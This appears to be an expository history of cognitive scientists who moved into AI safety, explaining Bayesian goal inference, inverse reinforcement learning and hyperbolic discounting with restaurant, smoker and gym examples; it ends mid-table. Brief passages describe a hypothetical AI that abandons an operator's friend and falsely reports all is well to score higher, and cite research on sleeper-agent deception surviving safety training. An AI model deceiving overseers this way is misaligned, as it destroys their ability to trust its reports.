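# Researchers who carried computational cognitive science into AI safety organizations

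## How a person's goals are inferred from what they do

In the 2010s a small group of researchers from MIT and Stanford, trained in computational cognitive science, went to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They worked mainly at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and at Ought, a nonprofit. They brought with them the technique of writing a computer program that models how a person decides what to do, then using it to infer from the person's actions what the person probably wanted. A choice between two restaurants can illustrate the basic version.

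### Why machines might have to learn what people value

AI safety researchers became interested in inferring goals because they worried that explicit instructions would leave too much out. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares argued that forbidding these things one at a time does not help much, because the system will take the nearest route that nobody has forbidden. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point more generally in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, he wrote, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values,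 and people may care a great deal about one of those. Soares suggested that a machine could perhaps learn what people value from examples, much as a system can learn to spot a cat in a video even though nobody can write the rule for it. But examples can also mislead, as Yudkowsky (2015) showed in *The Value Loading Problem* by describing a machine that learns from pictures of happy, smiling people and, once it is clever enough, fills the universe with microscopic smiley faces. So it matters a lot what evidence about human values the machine learns from and how it interprets that evidence. People's choices are one plentiful source.

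### Reasoning by conditioning

Bayesian cognitive science studies the mind as probabilistic inference. Researchers build a computer model that reasons under uncertainty about an everyday problem, give people the same problem, and compare the two sets of judgments. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum describe the field's central method in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*. Researchers represent what someone knows as a generative model, an account of the random steps that produce the world, and model reasoning as conditioning, which means fixing the observed facts and inferring what the rest probably looks like.

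A probabilistic program expresses such a model as ordinary code with random choices in it, so the program defines a probability distribution. For example, suppose a program flips three fair coins. If only the runs in which exactly two land heads are kept, the first coin is heads in two thirds of them. The programmer can make this inference by describing how the coins are flipped and which runs to keep, without writing a separate rule for reasoning from the total back to the first coin.

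### A choice between two restaurants

Inferring what a person wants in this way first requires a program that models how the person chooses. The usual program has states, which are ways things can turn out, and actions, which are things the person can do. Each action leads to the various states with certain probabilities. A utility is a number for how much the person likes a state. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible state's utility multiplied by its probability.

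The example comes from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, who wrote it in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that runs in a web browser. Tom is deciding where to eat. A meal can be bad, good or spectacular, and Tom's utilities for these are −10, 6 and 8. The Italian restaurant serves them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. So:

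Italian: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

French: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.3

A perfect maximizer would eat French every night. People are not like that, and the usual way to allow for it is softmax choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility times a noise parameter, alpha:

P(action) ∝ exp(alpha × expected utility of the action)

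With alpha at 1, the French restaurant gets a weight of exp(5.3), about 200, and the Italian a weight of exp(3.2), about 25. Dividing each weight by their sum gives Tom about an 89% chance of choosing French and an 11% chance of choosing Italian. At alpha = 0, he is equally likely to choose either. As alpha grows, his choices approach perfect maximization.

The choice probabilities depend only on alpha and the gap between the expected utilities, which is 2.1 in Tom's case. Adding 100 to every utility leaves them unchanged, and so does doubling every utility while halving alpha. This means we cannot tell someone who cares intensely and chooses sloppily from someone who cares mildly and chooses carefully, however many of their restaurant choices we observe. Evans and the other textbook authors still use softmax because it is simple and mathematically tractable, psychologists have tested it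 on human choices, and researchers who infer preferences from behavior already use it widely to model human error.

In the reverse problem, an observer knows the two restaurants and sees where the diner goes, but does not know the diner's utilities. In this example, the diner is either cautious, with Tom's utilities, or easygoing, with the same utilities except that a bad meal is worth 0 instead of −10. With alpha at 1 for both, the two diners choose as follows.

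| Diner | Utility of a bad meal | Expected utility, Italian | Expected utility, French | Chance of choosing Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| Easygoing | 0 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.35 |

The observer starts out thinking the diner is equally likely to be easygoing or cautious. Then the diner goes to the Italian restaurant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The products are 0.5 × 0.354 = 0.177 for the easygoing diner and 0.5 × 0.109 = 0.055 for the cautious one, so the probability that the diner is easygoing rises from 0.50 to about 0.76. A second Italian dinner raises it to 0.91. If the first dinner had been at the French restaurant, the probability would have fallen only to 0.42, since both kinds of diner usually go there.

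Both diners prefer the French restaurant, so an Italian dinner is a mistake for either of them. It is still evidence that the diner is the easygoing one, who loses less expected utility by it (0.6, against 2.1). The inference therefore depends heavily on how mistakes are modeled. If alpha is 0.1, both diners are so erratic that one Italian dinner raises the probability that the diner is the easygoing one only from 0.50 to 0.52. If alpha is 5, the same dinner raises it above 0.999. If both diners were perfect maximizers, neither would ever eat Italian, and Bayes' rule could not be applied to an Italian dinner.

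One can also infer alpha from a person's choices. The tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* keeps the same restaurants and Tom's utilities, supplies a list of about forty choices, three of them Italian, and has the program work out which values of alpha are credible. A value of about 1.2 fits that list best. This works because the utilities are known. When utilities and alpha are both unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same behavior. For example, a cautious diner with alpha at about 0.29 eats Italian exactly as often as an easygoing diner with alpha at 1. More varied choices can help, such as adding a third restaurant with a different mix of risks, and so can prior knowledge about the person, though the choices themselves still don't show which were errors.

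### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

The same inversion works for a series of actions, where the person has to plan. Researchers in machine learning and psychology both arrived at it and gave it different names. In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first methods for solving it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In psychology, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed the inversion as an account of how people make sense of one another in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. The three MIT researchers developed it further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

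The psychologists started from what they call the principle of rationality, the expectation that people will act efficiently to get what they want, given what they believe. Vision scientists sometimes describe seeing as inverse graphics, working back from an image to the scene that produced it. Understanding an action, on this account, is inverse planning: working back from the action to the goal behind the plan. Formally it is the restaurant calculation again, with a planner in place of the single choice:

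P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Inferring a person's goal from an action depends a good deal on what they could have done instead. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a web textbook by Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum, gives the example of Sally at a vending machine. Button a gives a bagel nine times in ten and otherwise a cookie. Button b is broken and gives either with equal chance. Sally presses b. She probably wants a cookie, even though b favors neither food, because she would probably have pressed a if she had wanted a bagel. If the observer starts out undecided and Sally presses each button in proportion to its chance of giving her what she wants, the probability that she wants a cookie is 0.70. If both buttons gave cookies with the same high probability, the observer would learn nothing from her choice.

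Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In their first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched a dot, representing an alien, move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid and the dot went around it, viewers thought A and B about equally likely, since the shortest route to either went that way. When there was a gap and the dot still went around, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path, then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment.

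The researchers compared these ratings with three planning models and a crude rule based only on the dot's latest move. The table shows how strongly each correlated with people's judgments.

| Assumption about the dot | Judging during the movement | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| It may have a subgoal on the way to a fixed goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
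| Its goal is whatever it last moved toward | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The best models' correlations with people's judgments are very high, but so are those of the crude rule. The two differ on a small set of animations in which the latest moves were ambiguous but the whole path was not. There people used the whole path, as the planning models do, and the crude rule failed. This is decent evidence that people infer goals by inverting a plan, though it is narrower than 0.97 suggests. The dots had no goals, only paths that the experimenters had drawn, so a close match shows that the model interprets behavior as people do. It doesn't show whether either interpretation would be correct about a real person, which is what matters for anyone who wants a machine to learn human values.

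The model with a single fixed goal had to treat every detour as random error, so it fitted best with a high level of noise. The model that allowed a change of goal could attribute some detours to a new goal, and it fitted best with much less noise. Its noise parameter, for which higher values mean less noise, was four times as high.

Ng and Russell approached the inversion from the engineering side. They defined the problem as extracting a reward function (their term for utilities) from observed, optimal behavior. They wanted to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems are optimizing. Their main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behavior because it makes every course of action equally good. They therefore preferred reward functions that make the observed behavior better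 than the alternatives by the widest margin. The Bayesian treatment instead keeps all the candidates and weights them by their prior probability. Despite this difference, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, present the two as one approach with different names in different settings, and Baker and colleagues also use both names for it.

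By the mid-2010s, people concerned with AI risk had taken up the idea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both players are scored by the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. Soares thought inverse reinforcement learning was a reasonable place to start but doubted that the existing versions were enough. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. A machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. If outcomes are judged by what the operator sees, the betrayal may well score higher. A method that defines preferences over observations therefore misses that the operator cares about the friend.

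A more ordinary problem is how these methods treat mistakes. Ng and Russell assumed that there were none. The softmax model includes mistakes but treats them as random, with worse ones less likely. That fits someone throwing a ball at a target fairly well. But some mistakes are regular enough to predict, like those of a smoker who has been trying for years to quit, or a student who always plans to finish early and always finishes just before the deadline.

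Suppose the cautious diner, who hates a bad meal, eats at the Italian restaurant ten evenings in a row out of habit. Each dinner multiplies the odds in favor of "easygoing" by about 3.2. An observer who started out undecided now puts the odds at roughly 130,000 to one that bad meals do not bother this person, and further evenings there only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. What can anyone learn about the wants of a person who makes systematic mistakes?

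## Who moved from the laboratories to the safety organizations

Two people did the most to bring that question into AI safety. Andreas Stuhlmüller had a doctorate in cognitive science and Owain Evans had one in philosophy, and both had spent years at MIT working on programs that model how people think and choose. Several others have some claim to similar credit, so this section counts a person as having moved if they trained in one of the laboratories, as a doctoral student, postdoc or paid researcher, and later took a paid job working on AI safety. Co-writing a paper with a laboratory does not count as training in it, and a professor who accepts a safety grant but stays in the same post does not count as having moved.

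Joshua Tenenbaum led a group in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, and Noah Goodman's Stanford laboratory grew out of the same circle. According to *Noah Goodman*, a profile from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, Goodman finished a doctorate in mathematics in 2003, entered cognitive science in 2005 as a postdoc at MIT, and left in 2010 for Stanford, where he runs the Computation and Cognition Lab. Vikash Mansinghka worked on probabilistic programming from the machine learning side at MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project.

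Few people from these groups moved into AI safety. The Computation and Cognition Lab lists 21 alumni on its website. Ten became assistant professors, and others went to companies such as Apple and Samsung. One is listed at a safety nonprofit (Stuhlmüller) and one at the AI company Anthropic (Jesse Mu). The list is somewhat out of date and gives no employer for Long Ouyang, who went to OpenAI, but correcting it would not change the overall pattern much.

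### Andreas Stuhlmüller

Stuhlmüller fits the definition most clearly. He received his doctorate from MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences in 2015, with Goodman and Tenenbaum as advisors. In his thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, he argued that probabilistic programs are a good way to think about thought, partly because they can represent reasoning about reasoning. In older formalisms, a researcher could condition a model on some facts, but the model could not contain a character who does any conditioning. A probabilistic program can contain such characters, such as Ann, who chooses a café by guessing where Bob will go while Bob guesses where she will go.

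Programs like that are slow to run because each character's inference contains the other's, so Stuhlmüller spent half of the thesis on algorithms. One merges and reuses repeated parts of the computation, which can make these nested models tractable. Another uses the answers of slower methods to learn how to infer likely causes directly from observations. He meant the algorithms partly as building blocks for explaining how human minds make such inferences. The abstract does not mention AI safety.

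Andreas Stuhlmüller later did research with Goodman at Stanford, where the laboratory lists him as both a graduate student and a postdoc. He then cofounded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split hard reasoning into small steps. He writes in his Foresight Institute profile, *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, that he is cofounder and chief executive of Elicit, which helps researchers and analysts bring evidence together for high-stakes decisions, at present mostly in the life sciences. He also writes that he cares a lot about whether AI will make people wise enough fast enough.

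### Owain Evans

Evans never studied in a cognitive science department. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2008 degree in philosophy and mathematics from Columbia and a 2015 philosophy doctorate from MIT. At MIT he taught an introduction to political philosophy and a course called Paradox and Infinity. MIT's library record of his thesis lists one advisor, the philosopher Roger White, but Evans also lists Mansinghka as a supervisor for machine learning.

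Evans learned modeling by working with people who did it. In 2009 and 2010 he published two papers with Tenenbaum's group. From 2013 to 2015 he was a research assistant at the Probabilistic Computing Project, and in 2014 he taught its programming language, Venture, in Cambridge, in Oxford, and at a summer school run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He counts as a mover under the definition used here because of the research job. If the definition required a degree from a cognitive science laboratory, he would not qualify, and Stuhlmüller would be the only clear case from the 2010s.

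### Helping and hindering

The earlier of the two papers, *Help or Hinder* (2009) by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, extended inverse planning from one figure pursuing a goal to two figures, one of which may care what happens to the other. It started from the old observation that people who watch simple shapes move around a screen readily say that one shape is helping or hindering another. Infants seem to do something similar. Viewers may be responding to visual cues, such as one shape pushing another in the direction it was already going, or they may be using inverse planning.

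To test the second explanation, the researchers needed a definition of helping that did not depend on what it looks like. They gave the possible helper this reward:

helper's reward = ρ × (the other's expected reward) − cost of the helper's own move

If ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other agent does well. If ρ is negative, it gains when the other does badly, so it hinders. Pushing someone along, clearing the path and stepping aside can all count as helping under this formula, though they look nothing alike.

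Twenty adults watched animations of a maze that contained a flower and a tree. A small figure was trying to reach one of the two, and its moves failed about 40% of the time. A large figure never failed and could push the small one around. Half of the 24 scenarios also included a boulder that only the large figure could move. The researchers stopped each scenario at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip, the viewers chose among four goals for the large figure: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the small figure or hindering it.

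The researchers compared inverse planning with a rule that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures. They fitted the rule to the viewers' answers by regression. The table gives each method's correlation with those answers.

| Goal of the large figure | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help the small figure | 0.86 | 0.67 |
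| Hinder the small figure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All goals together | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue rule was slightly better at identifying which object the large figure was after. It detected that the figure had a social goal but was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering. Among the social goals, its correlation was 0.44, against 0.73 for inverse planning. It also transferred badly between scenarios with and without a boulder. When the researchers fitted it to those without a boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation fell to 0.42, and the reverse gave 0.36. After the full-length animations, inverse planning's top-ranked goal matched the viewers' in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

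That is better evidence than the experiment with a single dot provided, where a crude rule nearly matched the planning models. It still comes from 20 people, and inverse planning also benefited somewhat because the researchers averaged over parameter ranges they had chosen for their good fit.

In one of the scenes where the model and viewers disagreed, the small figure stands at the entrance to the room with the flower. The large one comes up from below, pushes it one step toward the flower, and goes off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not, because the small figure was nearly there already and the large one could have saved itself the effort. According to the paper, people also often help someone toward a goal they think the person is unlikely to reach, which its formula does not allow for.

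The model also assumed that both figures knew the maze perfectly. Ullman and colleagues said a more realistic version would include agents with partial or false knowledge. Evans later took up false beliefs in his thesis.

### Bicycles and vacations

Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, in *Learning Structured Preferences* (2010), asked what people infer when the things someone chooses affect each other's value. It makes little sense to ask whether a person who wants a bicycle prefers wheels to frames, because that depends on which of them the person already has. Earlier models of preference inference gave each object, or each feature of an object, its own fixed value. Bergen, who shared first authorship with Evans, and his two co-authors instead borrowed three formulas from economics textbooks. Each gives the utility of a bundle with A units of one good and B units of another, and α is a weight between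 0 and 1:

Substitutes: α × A + (1 − α) × B

Complements: the smaller of α × A and (1 − α) × B

Cobb-Douglas: A^α × B^(1−α)

Two brands of cherry soda are substitutes, since either will do. Wheels and frames are complements, since extra wheels are useless without a frame. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula for cases in between, where the goods work best in some proportion but more of either one still helps a bit.

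In one of the experiment's scenarios, John booked a vacation last year. He chose three days on the beach and four on a cruise over four days on the beach and two on a cruise, at the same price. This year he can have five days of each, or eight on the beach and two on the cruise. Which should he take? With equal weights (α = 0.5), the formulas give these utilities:

| Relation between the goods | 4 beach, 2 cruise | 3 beach, 4 cruise | 5 beach, 5 cruise | 8 beach, 2 cruise |
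|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Complements | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All three formulas are consistent with John's choice last year, but they make different predictions for this year. He should be indifferent if beach days and cruise days are substitutes, but five of each is far better if they are complements. The model started with a prior over α rather than assuming equal weights, updated it on the first choice using the softmax rule, and averaged over the posterior to predict the second choice.

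The researchers recruited 480 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each person five or six of 11 scenarios. They kept the quantities the same across scenarios and changed the goods, so any difference in the answers would come from how people thought the goods worked together. The substitutes formula fitted people's answers best in all four scenarios with substitutes, and the complements formula did so in three of its four. In two of the three Cobb-Douglas scenarios, the substitutes formula fitted better than the Cobb-Douglas formula. Judging by the order of the results, John's vacation was one of the two.

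Simple rules also did about as well as the formulas. In the substitutes scenarios, a rule that always picks the bundle with more of the favorite good had correlations between 0.76 and 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for the matching formula. A rule that copies the ratio of the first choice did similarly well for complements. Bergen and colleagues pointed out that people were more confident about some choices than others, and that the formulas captured these differences better than the rules did. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people notice when two goods are complements, but it doesn't show whether they calculate anything like a utility.

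Bergen stayed in academia and became a linguist at the University of California, San Diego. Evans kept working on preferences. Both papers had been about how people interpret one another, so a model succeeded if it made the same guesses as the viewers. In his 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans instead asked how to learn what a person actually prefers.

The opening chapter of Evans's MIT thesis is philosophical. It distinguishes what people prefer from what they would prefer if they were better informed, and what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means. The next chapter covers people with false beliefs and people whose plans are inconsistent over time, and models each kind of flawed planner as a short program. The last returns to substitutes and complements. Evans had most of the ideas for the 2016 study of preference inference before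 he left MIT.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Evans left in 2015 for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, first as a postdoc and from 2017 as a research scientist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the institute in 2005, with an initial term of three years, to work on large questions about humanity's future. The institute wrote in its closing statement that it had brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. That explains why it could suit a researcher like Evans, whose work fell between philosophy, psychology and machine learning. Elon Musk gave the institute £1 million for AI research in 2015, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell.

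The statement lists eight key papers on AI safety from the institute's 19 years, and Evans co-wrote three of them. One is *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, the textbook that supplied the restaurant example. The others are a survey of AI experts on when they expected machines to outperform people and a paper about AI systems that do not lie.

The institute sat within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its relations with the faculty soured. By the institute's account, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. When the institute closed on April 16, 2024, a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom blamed "administrative headwinds" and a pressure to conform, and his colleague Anders Sandberg described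 a gradual suffocation by the faculty's bureaucracy. Both were on the losing side of the dispute, so their account is probably incomplete.

Evans joined Ought as a research scientist in 2019 while keeping his Oxford post, and he later set up Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In September 2025 his website listed him as director of Truthful AI, an affiliate of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and a member of Ought's board. He was recruiting fellows for January 2026 to study topics including deception in AI systems.

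### Co-authors with a different history

Goodman co-wrote the 2009 paper and the 2016 study. He advised one of the movers, Stuhlmüller, and worked with the other, but remained a professor himself through the 2010s. LawZero's profile says that since 2024 he has also been a research scientist at Google DeepMind, working on AI safety and on the later stages of training language models. By a strict reading of the definition, that made him a mover, nearly two decades after he arrived at MIT. In 2026, eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* listed him, still as a Stanford professor, among the five founders of Humans&, a company that wants AI to strengthen the way people work together.

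The textbook's other two authors, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, are not among the Stanford laboratory's alumni. Evans lists both as people he mentored in 2016. Salvatier worked with Evans on several papers in that period, including the survey of AI experts, and Evans now describes him as an independent researcher.

Filan, a computer science student at Berkeley who was already part of the AI safety community, passed the method on to other students. CHAI (2018) reported that he had spoken to about 30 students at a summer school that August about inverse reinforcement learning, the textbook and their relevance to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to METR's *Daniel Filan*, he received his doctorate in 2024 and managed research at MATS, a training program for safety researchers, before joining METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI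 systems. METR now lists him as former staff. He also hosts a podcast of interviews with safety researchers. The cases of Salvatier and Filan show that the method spread through teaching, but they are not evidence that cognitive scientists went into AI safety.

### Those who went to AI companies

Three more of Goodman's students went to companies that build AI systems. Ouyang completed a Stanford psychology doctorate in 2015 with *The effect of learning on learning*, the same year that Stuhlmüller and Evans finished at MIT. Goodman was the primary advisor, and Ouyang stayed on as a postdoc. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), a clear example of the laboratory's approach, showed how to write competing scientific theories as programs and have a computer search for an experiment likely to tell them apart.

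By 2020 Ouyang was co-writing OpenAI's papers on training language models from people's judgments. The bibliography *Long Ouyang* includes the 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback and has no later entries. The researchers wanted models to do what people meant, which was also the aim of preference inference, but their method made the models much easier to sell as well. Ouyang counts as a mover if work with both purposes counts as safety work.

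Michael Henry Tessler, the second author of the experiment-design paper, completed a psychology doctorate with Goodman in 2018, then did a postdoc at MIT with Tenenbaum and the linguist Roger Levy. He is now at Google DeepMind. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *MH Tessler*, describes him as a senior research scientist in London who works on the safety and alignment of language models and hopes they can help people deliberate. He meets every part of the definition. He trained in both of the main laboratories, but there he studied how people convey meaning, especially in generalizations.

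Jesse Mu, who also did a doctorate with Goodman, finished it in computer science in 2023 and joined Anthropic. The publications listed in *Jesse Mu* include *Sleeper Agents* (2024), about deceptive behavior that survives safety training, and a 2025 paper on defending models against users who try to get around their safeguards. Both are safety research, but Mu's doctoral research was on using language to train and interpret machine learning systems, and by 2023 a computer scientist did not need a background in cognitive science to be hired for such work. Tessler and Mu entered a field that already had large employers. When Evans and Stuhlmüller turned to AI safety, there were few such jobs, and they depended on grants.

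### Who paid

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from advanced technology, gave Evans at Oxford $227,212 in 2015 and $225,000 in 2018 for projects he ran with Stuhlmüller. In 2018 it also funded *Reverse-engineering fair cooperation*, a project by Tenenbaum and his former student Max Kleiman-Weiner, who puts the grant at $150,000 over two years. The three grants total about $602,000, a small sum even for academic computer science.

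The grant to Tenenbaum and Kleiman-Weiner did not lead anyone to move to a safety organization. Kleiman-Weiner had just finished his doctorate and stayed at MIT as a research scientist until 2020. He has been an assistant professor at the University of Washington's business school since 2024. His work on how people cooperate and judge one another's intentions drew on inverse planning. AI safety funders paid for some of it for a while, alongside larger sums from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and DARPA.

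In 2015, Evans and Stuhlmüller asked for money to improve inverse reinforcement learning. Their 2018 abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* (2023), lists it among the approaches that are arguably not "safely scalable", because an agent can drift away from human interests once it has more cognitive resources than the person overseeing it. They proposed studying whether people could do sophisticated reasoning by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks.

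In their 2015 application, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, Evans and Stuhlmüller made a narrower criticism, that existing algorithms usually did not account for people's mistakes. They proposed to develop algorithms that did, and to test whether the results matched people's own judgments about their preferences. They also planned to ask whether a machine could learn all human values this way. They published their algorithm with Goodman in 2016.

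## Modeling systematic mistakes: the 2016 preference study

Evans presented *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* in February 2016 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The proceedings list it under cognitive modeling. The safety grant supported all three authors, and Stuhlmüller and Goodman also had US military research funding. The paper opens with the example of a social network rather than with AI risk. The network shows people more of what they have chosen before, so if some of those choices were repeated mistakes, it will keep encouraging them.

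### The smoker who wants to quit

The paper's example of such a mistake is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* calls him Fred and rules out the easy explanations. Fred has tried to quit several times, and he knows what smoking does to his health and, from experience, what the cravings are like.

Suppose Fred smokes on 29 days out of 30. A softmax model with alpha at 1 can fit that record by setting the utility of smoking about 3.4 higher than the utility of not smoking, and it will then predict next month's smoking very well. But any softmax fit to this record implies that Fred prefers to smoke, because softmax always gives the better of two options a more than even chance. If Fred preferred not to smoke, even slightly, the model would predict smoking on fewer than half of the days, however noisy his choices were.

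If Fred really prefers not to smoke, noise is a poor explanation for his smoking. Even with alpha at zero, he would smoke only half the time. That much noise would also make him erratic about everything else, but people who can't stop smoking generally manage to get to work and stop at red lights. His error is systematic, meaning it is a predictable departure from the best choice, limited to one part of his life.

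False beliefs don't explain Fred's smoking well either. In a Bayesian model, a belief changes only when the person observes something. If Fred believed smoking was good for him only while he was smoking, he would have to observe something each time that changed his mind. The textbook's objection is that it's unclear what he could have observed, since a craving changes what he wants but isn't evidence about cigarettes.

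### Preferences that reverse

Evans and colleagues needed a model in which a person can want one thing in advance and choose another when the moment comes. They adopted hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists had used for decades to describe temptation and procrastination. The model multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the value falls. In the paper's example, k is 1 and d is measured in days.

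| Choice | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 | The agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 55 | $100 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 3.23 | 3.44 | $110 |

Both choices offer ten more dollars for one more day of waiting. Between today and tomorrow the discount factor drops by half, which outweighs the extra 10%. Between day 30 and day 31 it drops from 1/31 to 1/32, or about 3%, so the agent prefers to wait. But when day 30 arrives, the $100 is available immediately and is valued at 100, while the $110 is valued at 55, so the agent who had planned to wait takes the $100.

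Such reversals cannot happen under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, because it takes the same fraction off for every day of delay. If the daily factor is 0.95, $110 a day later is worth $104.50 on the day the $100 is paid, so the person always waits, whether that day is tomorrow or next month. If the factor is 0.9, the $110 is worth $99, and the person never waits. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) restate an old result that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals. They also cite a large body of behavioral research suggesting that people fit the hyperbolic curve better, which allows reversals such as Fred resolving at night not to smoke the next day and then smoking.

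### What the agent expects of itself

A discount curve describes how much a later reward is worth now. Two people with the same curve may still plan differently, because a plan also depends on what a person expects to do later, and people can be wrong about that. Evans and colleagues used a distinction from economics between naive agents, who don't foresee their own changes of mind, and sophisticated agents, who do.

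Both kinds choose by the softmax rule from the restaurant example, now applied to a series of actions:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(alpha × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The function C gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when it considers that action from d steps away. When the agent acts, d is 0. U is the ordinary utility. The second equation adds the action's discounted utility to the utility the agent expects afterward, where s′ and a′ are the next state and action.

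Nobody tells the agent what a′ will be. It has to predict its own next choice, and the two kinds of agent differ only in that prediction:

Naive: a′ comes from C(s′, d + 1)

Sophisticated: a′ comes from C(s′, 0)

The naive agent predicts tomorrow's choice as if it will still measure each reward's delay from today. The sophisticated agent knows that its delay will reset to zero tomorrow and that it will then give the nearest reward much more weight. It still discounts the results of that choice from today, so the two agents have the same preferences and differ only in how well they predict their own choices.

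An example from Skalse and Abate shows the difference. Buying a gym membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterward 30. The agent can go home at any point, which has a utility of 0. With k = 1, the agent at home considers what it would do once it had the membership.

From one step away, the naive agent values exercise at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. This is better than 0, so it expects to exercise. Adding the −1 for the membership gives a total of 1, so it buys. Once at the gym, it values exercise at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and goes home. The sophisticated agent does this last calculation before buying. It sees that it would go home without exercising, leaving only the −1 for the membership, so it neither buys nor exercises.

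Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute agent, which makes a plan at the start and sticks to it even if its preferences later change. It would buy the membership and use it. The 2016 study doesn't include this type, only naive agents, sophisticated agents, and agents that don't discount.

### The donut store and the vegetarian cafe

In the study, each agent walks through a neighborhood, represented as a small grid, from a starting point to a place to eat. The options include a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start than D2. The shortest route to the cafe passes D2, but a longer one avoids it.

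Alice takes the shortest route toward the cafe but stops at donut shop D2 and eats there. If she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted donuts, she should have gone to donut shop D1, so she made a mistake either way. Beth takes the longer route and eats at the cafe, which also looks like a mistake because the shorter route was open.

Each restaurant has one utility when the agent arrives and another one step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting now and disappointing soon after. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe is worth 0 on arrival and 14 a step later. For both Alice and Beth, the cafe is worth 14 in total and a donut 4. With k = 1, no utility lost by walking and no random errors, their options have the following values.

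| Where she stands | Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | D1 | 3 | 1.30 |
| At the start | D2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| At the start | Cafe, short way | 6 | 1.75 |
| At the start | Cafe, long way | 8 | 1.40 |
| Next to D2 | D2 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Next to D2 | Cafe | 3 | 2.80 |

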